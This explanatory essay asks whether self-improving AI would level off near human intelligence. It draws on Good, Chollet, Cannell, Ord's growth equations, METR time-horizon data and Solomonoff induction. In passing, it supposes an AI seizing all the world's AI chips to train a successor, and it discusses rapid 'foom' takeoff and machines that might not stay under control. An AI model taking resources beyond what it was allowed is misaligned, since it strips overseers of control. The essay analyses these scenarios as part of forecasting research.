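# Whether Self-Improving AI Levels Off Because General Intelligence Is Already Near Its Best

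## The argument for a plateau near human level

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about where such a loop would lead. Many expect it to run far past human ability. Others expect progress to level off, and some of them think this would happen near human level. They argue that general intelligence has a ceiling and that the human brain is already not far below it. If they are right, a self-improving AI would reach roughly human ability and stay there. Further work would make it faster and cheaper to run, but would not let it solve problems beyond human minds.

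That reasoning combines three claims: general intelligence has a ceiling, humans are already near it, and being near it would keep AI from becoming vastly more capable than people. Someone could accept the first but deny the second, or accept the first two and still doubt the third.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The classic statement of the self-improvement loop comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last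 invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

The argument depends heavily on the definition, which puts the machine above every human designer from the start. Good guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the money. He gave no derivation. He treated human level as an unremarkable point that machines could pass with modest extra spending, which believers in a plateau deny.

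Good had considered a ceiling himself. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he allowed that machines might only ever be good for jobs that need an immense memory and a modicum of intelligence, and that their music and poetry might look uninspired beside the work of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. That ceiling was lower than the one discussed today, since it lay below human genius. In a note to the same essay, he wondered why people in general are not much more intelligent. He suggested that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as a business or a country can, or that the neuron might already be as small as electrical noise permits and the head as large as a human body can carry. Machines might also become too hard to organise, but the limits on heads and bodies would not apply to them.

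The term "recursive self-improvement" is now used more loosely than for the process Good described. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), applies it even when humans still do almost all of the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement can end in a plateau, so someone can predict a plateau without denying that recursive self-improvement is under way.

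### What an AI could improve

An AI that works on its successors can improve three things: algorithms, hardware and data. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the best-known defender of the intelligence explosion, concentrates on the first two. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes a system that uses its cognitive labour to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and then uses the resulting increase in cognitive labour the same way. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* gives an example of an AI generating its own data. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, used no human games and learned by playing itself millions of times.

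A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a single multiplication, and researchers usually measure the computation used in a training run by its total FLOP. Because these totals are so large, researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell (2023) estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP. He guessed that the equivalent of everything a human brain computes while growing up would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP on AI chips, a range of two orders of magnitude.

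Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so unlike raw FLOP, it accounts for the quality of the algorithm. Suppose a new training method reaches the old level of performance with a tenth of the FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method is then worth a run of 10²⁶ with the old one, and effective compute has risen by an order of magnitude without any new hardware. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If algorithms have a ceiling, it would stop this kind of progress first.

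### The four premises

Laid out in steps, the argument for a plateau near human level runs as follows.

1. The efficiency of general-purpose learning and reasoning has an upper bound.
2. The human brain, and the neural networks that resemble it, are close to that bound.
3. More hardware, more data or more copies do not make up for a bounded algorithm.
4. Self-improvement therefore saturates, and from then on it yields cheaper intelligence, not greater intelligence.

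More efficient intelligence here means solving the same problems with less money, time or energy. Greater intelligence means solving problems that human-level minds would not solve with any practical amount of these resources.

The conclusion fails without the third premise, because a limit on efficiency is not in itself a limit on output. A power station whose turbines already run at the highest efficiency physics allows will still make twice the electricity from twice the fuel. So anyone who argues for a plateau needs a further reason to think that adding resources stops making a mind more capable. François Chollet and Jacob Cannell hold the views closest to this argument, but neither defends all four steps.

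### Chollet's optimality bound

Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, which prompted MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He made the claim about a ceiling in posts from March 2026, which the economics writer Noah Smith quotes at length in his newsletter, Noahpinion. Chollet objects to picturing intelligence as a quantity like height, so that a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he writes. He compares raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than to building a tower, which can always be made taller. Once a ball is nearly a perfect sphere, each correction is smaller than the last and hardly anyone can tell the difference.

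The ratio describes roughly how efficiently a learner converts experience into skill. If two learners have the same background knowledge and see the same few examples of an unfamiliar task, the more intelligent one, in this sense, ends up better at it. This is usually called sample efficiency, meaning how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. Such a ratio plausibly has a maximum. Smith points out that a finite body of data holds a finite amount of information, so even a perfect model with infinite computing power can extract only what is there. This is decent support for the first premise.

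Chollet offers much less support for the second premise. In his remark about the ball, he describes what happens "at some point" but doesn't say how close people are to that point. In a further post he writes that smart humans "aren't quite at the optimal bound yet on an individual level". The word "quite" suggests a small gap, but in the passages Smith quotes, Chollet doesn't measure the gap or explain how anyone would.

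In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* (2026), Alex Towell, a blogger who disagrees with Chollet, quotes the first post and then restates it as a stronger claim. In his version, the optimum is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction, and human intelligence is already close to it. The passages from Chollet that Towell and Smith quote don't mention Solomonoff induction or state outright that people are close to the optimum.

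Chollet does offer some support for the third premise. He grants that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but says these are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". On this view, a person with a notebook, a database and a computer already has most of these advantages, so the machine could do little that the person can't.

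This is the weakest part of his case. Towell objects that a notebook stores things but does not help anyone think about them together. You can write down 500 variables and look up any of them in a second, but you can still relate only about seven at a time, so you will miss a pattern that exists only across all 500. Noahpinion similarly objects that people working in teams must compress what they know into speech and writing, while a single AI system can work on a vast, diffuse pattern without breaking it into pieces. If either is right, an AI that learns as efficiently as a human but has a much larger working memory would reach results that people with tools do not.

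Smith takes up Chollet's idea to explain why, in 2026, AI models were settling open problems in mathematics while employment and productivity looked much as before. Diminishing returns, where each further gain in intelligence is harder to achieve or has less effect than the last, would explain this. Ordinary bottlenecks such as regulation and slow-moving institutions would also explain it, a point Smith attributes to the writer Ruxandra Teslo. The lack of much economic change is therefore poor evidence for a ceiling on intelligence.

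### Cannell on evolution and deep learning

Cannell comes at the subject as an engineer, and his opponent is Yudkowsky. The scenario that he disputes goes by the nickname "foom": an AI near human level becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent within days or hours. In Cannell's accounting, the power of a system comes down to a product:

power = (intelligence per FLOP) × (FLOP that the available energy and money can buy)

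For foom to happen, one of the factors must increase suddenly. Cannell thinks that the second, compute, cannot do so quickly. He estimated in 2023 that fewer than a million top-end AI chips existed, and that together they could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in a day. If training a human-level system takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and each level above that takes ten times as much as the one before, then an AI that seized all of those chips could not quite train a system one level higher within a week. If human level takes only 10²⁴ FLOP, he allows perhaps three steps in the same week, and growth in the number of chips would change the estimate further.

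That leaves intelligence per FLOP, the part of his argument that bears on the plateau. Evolution, he writes, has run vast experiments for hundreds of millions of years and has repeatedly arrived at similar general designs for brains in distantly related lineages. Human researchers then repeated much of that search faster and reached the same result, neural networks that carry out approximate Bayesian inference (updating beliefs in proportion to evidence). This convergence makes it seem unlikely that a design many orders of magnitude better remains undiscovered. He writes that today's "giant inscrutable matrices" are "probably about as good as it gets".

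He draws an analogy to video games. Each new generation of consoles let programmers do new things, and within a few years they had found nearly everything the machine could do. No engineer, however clever, could run a modern game engine on an Atari 2600. If software catches up with hardware that quickly, there should be few algorithms left for an AI to discover.

The agreement between evolution and deep learning is stronger evidence the more independent the two searches were. Cannell himself describes the researchers as having copied or replicated evolution's search, and calls the resulting networks "brain-inspired". To the extent that they copied, the second result adds little to the first. Chollet disagrees that the two designs are the same. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he calls the brain "an entirely different beast" from a deep network, which in his view fits curves to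 past data and adapts badly to anything new. The two writers most useful to the second premise therefore disagree about half of it, since Cannell puts brains and neural networks in the same efficient family, while Chollet praises only the brain.

Cannell also claims less than readers sometimes assume. He calls fast foom "possible but unlikely" and says he is not claiming that the human brain is perfectly optimised for intelligence. In a footnote, he reports finding potential for "perhaps a few" orders of magnitude of improvement in software, though he expects that developers would need much of it just to reach powerful general AI. In a passage Cannell quotes, Yudkowsky says the brain's software is not even 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum, which would leave room for more than two orders of magnitude of improvement. Yudkowsky is measuring from the brain and Cannell from the AI of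 2023, but their disagreement is still largely about how suddenly anyone could achieve the gains.

Cannell is closer to an opponent of the third premise. He notes that AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo Zero, was no better than the human brain at learning from data. It beat people at Go by playing far more games than anyone could in a lifetime, so in this case more data made up for the lack of a more sample-efficient algorithm. He adds that Go is a tiny world, which suits a small, fast network better than a brain. But he writes that in the real world scaling has "no limit in sight", and that larger networks will keep producing more capable predictive models as long as data and computation hold out. He expects AI systems to think much faster than people, to go on absorbing knowledge indefinitely, and to bring about an enormous transformation. His essay is evidence against a sudden jump, but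 citing it as evidence for a permanent levelling-off is a stretch.

### Three meanings of "near-optimal"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the phrase "near-optimal", which has no clear meaning unless the writer says what is being measured. Writers apply it to physical hardware, learning from data, and results on tasks. Near-optimal hardware, whether a brain or a chip, gets nearly as much computation out of each joule as physics permits. A near-optimal learner acquires a skill from almost as little experience as any learner could. A near-optimal result on a task is one that nobody, however clever, could improve on by much.

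A taxi's engine may turn fuel into motion about as well as any engine of its kind could, even if the driver is new in town and needs forty trips to learn a route that a colleague would learn in two. An efficient engine also doesn't guarantee that the passenger reaches the station by the fastest route. Conversely, a poor driver can get a result close to the best possible. If every street in the city is jammed, the worst driver arrives about as soon as the best, because no one could get there much faster.

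Cannell's calculation of the brain's energy use concerns hardware, while Chollet's conversion ratio concerns how quickly a system learns from experience. Cannell's argument about algorithms is closer to Chollet's, though he measures computation in FLOP rather than the amount of experience. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Noahpinion, argue instead that the tasks themselves limit performance. They think that many real-world tasks have a high "irreducible error", a share of mistakes that comes from chance in the events themselves, and that human performance is already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

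If they are right, they supply the reason the third premise lacks, because extra hardware and extra copies cannot raise accuracy beyond what a task allows. But that reason has to be established separately for each task. It may hold for predicting elections and fail for proving theorems or designing drugs, and they count chess among the tasks where AI has far surpassed people. Evidence that the brain uses little energy, or that children learn from few examples, does not show which tasks leave AI little room to improve on people.

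Opponents of the plateau argument reply that it would be strange for progress to end at human level. One participant in the online debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* calls this "an odd coincidence". Yudkowsky adds that people have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms, and that an AI could do all of this, so its growth should outpace anything in human history. These opponents also don't need to assume that intelligence is a single scale. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that it is not, but that there are still levels that AI has not reached.

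## How a ceiling would stop self-improvement

How far a self-improving AI would go depends on how much each gain helps produce the next, and on whether something eventually stops the gains. Toby Ord analyzes both in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, with equations that economists have long used to describe growth. The equations cannot show how high a ceiling is, but they do separate a ceiling from ordinary diminishing returns, two things people often confuse.

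### Growth that feeds on itself

Let A be some measure of an AI system's ability, and let dA/dt be the rate at which A rises. If the system helps to build its successors, that rate depends on the level it has already reached. The usual way to write this is

dA/dt = k × A^r

where k sets the overall speed and the exponent r determines how much present ability contributes to further progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress, which gives exponential growth, like money earning compound interest. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate, so A grows more slowly than an exponential. At r = 0, ability does nothing to speed up progress and A rises in a straight line. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate, and the curve bends upward so sharply that it reaches infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call that point a singularity.

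Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Shape of growth | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | straight line | 2 times as long | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 1.41 times as long | 75 years |
| 1 | exponential | the same | 10 years |
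| 1.5 | hyperbolic | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |
| 2 | hyperbolic | half as long | 2 years |

Ten doublings multiply A by 1,024, or about three orders of magnitude. With r = 2, the doublings take a year, then six months, then three months, and so on. Because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, find the same dividing line at 1 in a more general model, where computation, data, energy and capital also change over time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. He takes the singularity as a sign that the equation must stop describing the system before that date.

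### When AI does the research

The growth law leaves open what r is. Recent work on self-improvement takes its answer from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 proposed this equation for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ is at most 1 and represents what economists call stepping on toes. Twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β is greater than 0 and represents fishing out, which means that people find the easy ideas first and later ones take more effort. With a fixed number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than exponentially, because the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1. Jones argued that technology grew exponentially in the past because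 the population did too, which kept adding researchers.

AI changes what L is. Suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people, and let A now measure how efficiently they use computation. A system that needs half the computation can run twice as many copies on the same chips. The amount of research labour is then the total computation C multiplied by the efficiency A, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

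dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C changes slowly enough to treat as constant, this is the original growth law with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra AI researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Some economists instead quote the ratio λ/β, which is above 1 under the same condition.

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. With a fixed human workforce, r is 0.5, and ten doublings take 75 years if the first takes one year. If the workforce instead consists of AI researchers whose numbers grow with their own efficiency, r is 1.2, and the same ten doublings take less than six years. Whether λ or β is larger in reality is an empirical question.

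Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion, because the number of copies rises but each copy remains only as good as a human researcher. He treats the model as a lower bound, since an AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Someone who believes intelligence plateaus near human level would deny that possibility but could accept the rest of the model, which only requires AI to become more efficient.

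### Diminishing returns do not end growth

Fishing out is a form of diminishing returns, and in Jones's equation it can slow growth by any amount but never stop it. A^r stays above zero however large A becomes, so the next doubling always takes a finite time. Even if r is −1, so that every gain makes the next one slower in absolute terms, A grows as the square root of time and eventually passes every level. Ord's paper includes a more extreme case, in which the rate of progress shrinks exponentially as A rises. A then grows only as the logarithm of time, but it still has no upper limit.

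Ord traces the model's unending growth to the form of its equation. A power law is scale-free, meaning that ideas get harder to find in the same proportion at every level, so no level can be the last. That is a convenient assumption, and nobody has shown that it holds indefinitely. The model's growth is not evidence against a ceiling, because it follows from this assumption.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that an AI might improve itself infinitely many times while its total gain stayed within a bound. Yampolskiy (2017), also a computer scientist, replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* that shrinking gains can also add up to infinity, as they do in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... . Both are right, because the total depends on how fast the gains shrink. If each gain is half the last, the total never passes twice the first gain, but the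 total in Yampolskiy's series eventually passes any number, although it takes more than 12,000 steps to pass ten. Knowing that each improvement is smaller than the last is therefore not enough to determine whether a ceiling exists.

In practice, growth without a ceiling can be slow enough to look like a plateau. In the r = 0 row of the table, a thousandfold gain takes a thousand years, so the absence of a ceiling would matter little to anyone watching. But adding researchers or chips will speed up a system slowed by diminishing returns, while it will do nothing for one that has reached a true ceiling.

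### Adding a ceiling

To put a ceiling into the model, Ord subtracts a term that starts out tiny and grows faster than the rest. Write f(A) for whatever growth law holds when there is no ceiling, such as k × A^r. Then

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)²/K

where K is a large number. Taking out the common factor makes it easier to read:

dA/dt = f(A) × (1 − f(A)/K)

The bracket is the share of the original speed that remains. When f(A) is a millionth of K, the system loses a millionth of its speed, which is too little to notice. When f(A) is half of K, the system runs at half speed. When f(A) = K, the bracket is zero and growth stops. The level of A at which this happens is the ceiling.

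If f(A) is k × A, the result is the logistic curve, the S-shape that biologists use for a population filling its habitat. A rises almost exponentially at first, gains the most per year at half the ceiling, and then flattens. The same term also prevents explosive growth. If f(A) = A², A would reach infinity in finite time without a ceiling, but with K at a million, A levels off at 1,000, because 1,000² is a million.

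A high exponent r therefore speeds up improvement without raising the ceiling, so evidence that AI research is accelerating does not refute Chollet's optimality bound. Proving the bound would not rule out an intelligence explosion below it either, because a ceiling does not determine how quickly a system reaches it.

Ord suggests that the damping term might represent either of two things. A system might run out of room for improvement as it approaches some kind of perfection, like the ball in Chollet's analogy that engineers make rounder and rounder. Or its own size and complexity might hinder it, as Good feared would happen to brains with too many neurons. In the second case, growth could stop well short of any optimum, so leveling off would not by itself show that AI was near-optimal.

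### Six kinds of ceiling

Ord lists six limits that could make self-improvement level off. He calls the highest one the limits of intelligence itself. A perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments to learn facts about the world. It could lose a game that was stacked against it, and it might be unable to predict some chaotic systems. Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, which researchers have solved completely, so no player, however intelligent, could improve on the solution. The "irreducible error" that Narayanan and Kapoor see in forecasting elections is a limit of this kind.

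Another kind of ceiling limits intelligence per unit of resource. Even the best algorithm on the best hardware needs energy, and the solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. A cap on Chollet's conversion ratio would be a ceiling of this kind, with experience as the resource. Such a ceiling limits what a system gets from each unit, but it limits the system's total ability only when the supply of units runs out.

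Two more limits belong to particular technologies. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best algorithm for the same computation. For hardware, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) roughly estimates that present chip technology can improve by about two orders of magnitude, and that the total improvement could be about six if engineers could approach the physical limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. On those figures, an AI that designed chips could reach the first limit and still improve them by a factor of about 10,000 if it could find another technology. The limit on neural networks matters for Cannell's argument. If evolution and deep learning have both arrived at the same family of designs, that may show that the family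 is close to the best it can be, but a different family could still be better.

The last two are more mundane. Training data may lack information about whole domains, especially things that people know but do not put into words, so even a very intelligent system could not learn certain skills. Self-improvement might also stall before any of these points because of a defect in the AI that started it.

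The argument for a plateau holds only if one of these limits lies near human level and AI cannot get around it. The limits on chips, network designs and data could well fall there by accident, since today's AI learns largely from human writing. But further research might remove these limits by changing the chips, the algorithm or the source of data. Nobody could remove the limits of intelligence itself, but there is no obvious reason they would be at human level on most tasks. Yampolskiy thinks they may be so far away that they never affect AI in practice.

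Jafari and colleagues add more practical limits by converting a data centre's power supply, cooling and memory bandwidth into caps on how fast an AI can improve. These caps can rule out runaway growth while they hold, but an owner with enough money can raise them by building another data centre, so they give little support to the idea of a permanent plateau.

### The shortest possible loop

The equations so far treat self-improvement as a smooth flow. Real improvement comes in generations, because engineers have to finish a model before it can help them build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and he shows that it matters more than the size of each gain. If every generation takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many fit before any given date, and their finite gains cannot add up to infinity. A singularity needs generation times that shrink towards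 zero so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Even modest gains per generation would then be enough, as long as their total has no bound.

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985 in which computer speeds double every two years and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of doubling them. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third takes six months. By the end of the fourth year, their speed is infinite. If no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips, the first five doublings still take just under four years, but after that speed doubles once a month. It then never becomes infinite, though it still grows exponentially, by a factor of about 4,000 a year.

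Ord thinks a floor of this kind is very likely. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving the main training run takes months, and replacing the lithography machines that print advanced chips could take decades. The quickest improvement loops change only a small part of the system, so they soon run out of useful changes unless the slower loops also make progress.

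With both a floor on generation time and a ceiling on ability, Ord expects an explosion to pass through four phases, which he numbers from zero:

- **Phase 0:** people do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI takes over more of the work and the loop gets shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
- **Phase 2:** the loop is as short as it can be, and growth is exponential again at a much higher rate.
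- **Phase 3:** the ceiling makes itself felt, and the curve bends over into a plateau.

This outline assumes that each cycle of self-improvement multiplies ability by a constant factor, which might not happen. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for recursive self-improvement, warns that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next generation quicker, and that the cost of checking each new system may rise. In that case Phase 1 could be weak or absent. The floor also limits the outcome much less than the ceiling does. Ord notes that if AI merely made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would see a decade of progress every year.

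### How long headroom lasts

Headroom is the distance between the present level and the ceiling. Suppose algorithms become six times more efficient each year, about the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025. A factor of six is 0.78 orders of magnitude, so the number of years a self-improving AI would take to use up the headroom is the headroom, in orders of magnitude, divided by 0.78.

| Headroom | Years at sixfold a year | Years to reach 90% of the ceiling, with logistic slowing | Years at ten times the pace, without slowing |
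|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.13 |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 6.4 | 7.7 | 0.64 |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 15.4 | 16.6 | 1.5 |

The figure of 12 orders of magnitude is Forethought's rough estimate for software. "Ten times the pace" means that ten years of progress happen in one. If the usual gain is sixfold a year, the gain in that one year would be about 60 million-fold (6^10) rather than sixtyfold.

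The second and fourth columns leave out the slowing near the ceiling. On a logistic curve, a system has reached only about half the ceiling by the time it would have reached all of it without slowing. The third column includes the slowing, which adds a little over a year whatever the headroom. That nearly doubles the time when only one order of magnitude is left, but makes little difference when twelve are left.

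Going from one order of magnitude to twelve would take about 14 years at today's speed, and less than a year and a half at ten times that speed. Self-improving AI could therefore reach even a distant ceiling quickly, so a plateau in the 2030s would not show that the ceiling had been near human level in 2026.

### A ceiling seen from below

On a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate falls linearly with the fraction of the ceiling reached. The system still grows at 99 per cent of its full rate at a hundredth of the ceiling, and at 90 per cent at a tenth. With the figures above, growth at a tenth of the ceiling would have slowed from sixfold to about fivefold a year, and the system would reach half the ceiling roughly 15 months later. Steady progress therefore rules out only a very close ceiling.

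How much warning there is depends on r. The table gives the share of full speed that remains at different heights.

| Level reached | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the ceiling | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1/10 of the ceiling | 68% | 90% | 99% |
| 1/2 of the ceiling | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The more explosive the growth, the later the ceiling visibly slows it. This holds only for Ord's particular damping term, and a real ceiling could slow growth earlier or more abruptly. Still, it gives the plateau argument a testable consequence. If today's neural networks were within a factor of two or three of the best possible efficiency, as a strong reading of the second premise implies, algorithmic progress should already be much slower than it was.

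Jafari and colleagues propose that AI companies track how much faster improvement becomes as capability rises, and use this to estimate the exponent and test for runaway growth. Ord is sceptical because whether growth explodes depends on the whole curve, including the part that no system has reached. A high exponent over a short stretch is therefore only weak evidence of what comes later. Such measurements are also weak evidence about a ceiling, because f(A) can be well above zero across the measured range and fall to zero just beyond it.

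A dispute over METR's data shows that a curve can fit past progress well without proving whether progress will level off. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR found that the horizon had grown exponentially since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models from the same data and found that the point of fastest growth had already passed, in June 2025. Their S-curve matched the horizons much more closely than METR's exponential did, but they acknowledge that the comparison was unfair because they fitted the horizon itself, while METR fitted its logarithm. They also say that the data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or an S-curve.

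Newer data don't fit that S-curve. Its midpoint fell in mid-2025, when METR estimated the best models' time horizon at around two hours. A symmetrical S-curve levels off at twice its midpoint height, so the fit implied a ceiling of roughly four hours. The Decoder reports that in March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours (with a range from 8.5 to 55), which was about as long as its tasks could measure.

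Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which two S-curves are multiplied together. One represents a model's basic ability, and the other represents the step-by-step reasoning that developers began to train into models in 2024. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves keeps rising steeply until the last one flattens. A field can therefore appear to grow exponentially even though every technique in it has a ceiling, as long as new techniques keep arriving. The March result doesn't refute this version, which stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026. The version can't predict whether another technique will arrive, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field.

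### Bounded on one scale, unbounded on another

The argument so far depends on A measuring ability in some sensible unit. There is no agreed unit, and Ord shows that the choice of unit can create or remove a ceiling.

Some changes of unit alter the shape of growth but not whether it has a ceiling. Chess players' Elo ratings are a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so every 400 points gained multiplies the odds of winning against a given opponent by ten. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which means their odds of winning have improved exponentially. A number grows without limit whenever its logarithm does, so either both measures have a ceiling or neither does.

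Whether reliability has a ceiling depends on how it is measured. A system that completes 99 per cent of the steps in its work correctly is already close to the maximum of 100 per cent. However, the average number of steps between mistakes is 100 at 99 per cent reliability, 1,000 at 99.9 per cent and 10,000 at 99.99 per cent, and it goes to infinity as reliability approaches 100 per cent. Ord compares this with the edge of a black hole, where early equations gave an infinite value that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

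Which scale matters depends on the work. On a single step, a system that is right 99 per cent of the time looks almost as good as one that is right 99.99 per cent of the time. But on a job of 1,000 steps where any mistake means failure, the first system succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, and the second about nine times in ten. This is a problem for Chollet's comparison with a nearly perfect ball, because improvements too small to notice on one step may still decide whether a long piece of work succeeds.

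An unbounded measure can also exaggerate what a system has achieved. Ord says that METR's time horizon is somewhat like a time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, at any length, but could still learn slowly or lack creativity. Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The choice of task matters even more. METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work, partly because the models see poorly.

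Effective compute, the measure behind the 12 orders of magnitude, has the same weakness. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a program can check. Ord thinks performance might level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited effective compute. An AI could then have enormous room to become more efficient and still be no better than people at some kinds of work.

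## What the best possible learner would be

The plateau argument starts from the claim that learning and reasoning can become only so efficient. For one kind of learning, predicting what comes next from what came before, mathematicians can define a perfect learner exactly. Ray Solomonoff described this learner in 1964, and it is the optimum in Towell's restatement of Chollet. It is therefore the natural place to look for a limit and for how far people are from it.

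### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff treated any body of data as a string of 0s and 1s, and any explanation of the data as a computer program that prints the string. Many programs print the same string but continue it differently. Solomonoff induction keeps all of them and predicts the next digit by weighted vote. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves its weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes this as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence with Occam's advice to prefer the simplest.

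Suppose the digits so far are 01010101 and only three programs output them. In reality infinitely many do, and their lengths depend on the programming language, so the lengths in this example are invented.

| Program | Length | Relative weight | Ninth digit | Tenth digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 forever | 12 bits | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Print 01 four times, then 1 forever | 20 bits | 1/256 | 1 | 1 |
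| Repeat 010101011 forever | 22 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The probability that the ninth digit is 0 is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/256 + 1/1,024), or 99.5 per cent. If the digit is 1 instead, that rules out the first program. The second program has four times the weight of the third, so the method then gives an 80 per cent probability that the tenth digit is 1.

If the shortest program that generates an endless sequence is K bits long, the probabilities that the method gives to the wrong digit at each step add up to at most K × ln 2, or about 0.69K. This is because the method gives the entire sequence a probability of at least 2^−K, the weight of the true program. That probability is the product of the probabilities it gave to each correct digit, and an infinite product of this kind can stay at or above 2^−K only if nearly all the numbers in it are very close to 1. For a 12-bit program, the total error is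 at most 8.3. For a million-bit program, it could be about 693,000, so complicated processes take longer to learn. A similar bound covers random processes, such as tosses of a biased coin.

No computable predictor can do much better than Solomonoff induction in the long run. Losses here are measured in bits, and a predictor loses one bit when it gives a 50 per cent chance to the digit that comes up. Rathmanner and Hutter's results imply that Solomonoff induction loses at most about 1,000 bits more than a predictor whose program is 1,000 bits long, however long the sequence. This is good support for the first premise, at least for prediction.

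But a rival with a long program may start far ahead. The human genome holds about six billion bits, so the guarantee allows a learner with human instincts to lead by billions of bits over an ideal learner that begins with no knowledge of Earth. In a lifetime of limited data, that lead could matter more than the ideal learner's perfection. A fair comparison would give both the same starting knowledge, which can greatly reduce the bound on future errors. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a sequence that repeats one complex image, which takes about a million bits to describe. The bound is around a million before the learner sees the first copy and tiny afterwards, because the shortest program for the rest of the sequence only has to copy the image.

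### Why nobody can run it

To calculate the vote, you would need to know every program that prints the digits seen so far. Suppose a 9-bit program has run for a week and printed nothing. It may never print anything, but if it printed 010101011 tomorrow, it would outweigh the 12-bit program in the table by eight to one, and the chance of a 1 as the ninth digit would jump from half a per cent to 89 per cent. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually finish. Running more programs for longer brings the weights closer to their true values, but nobody can work out how far off they still are.

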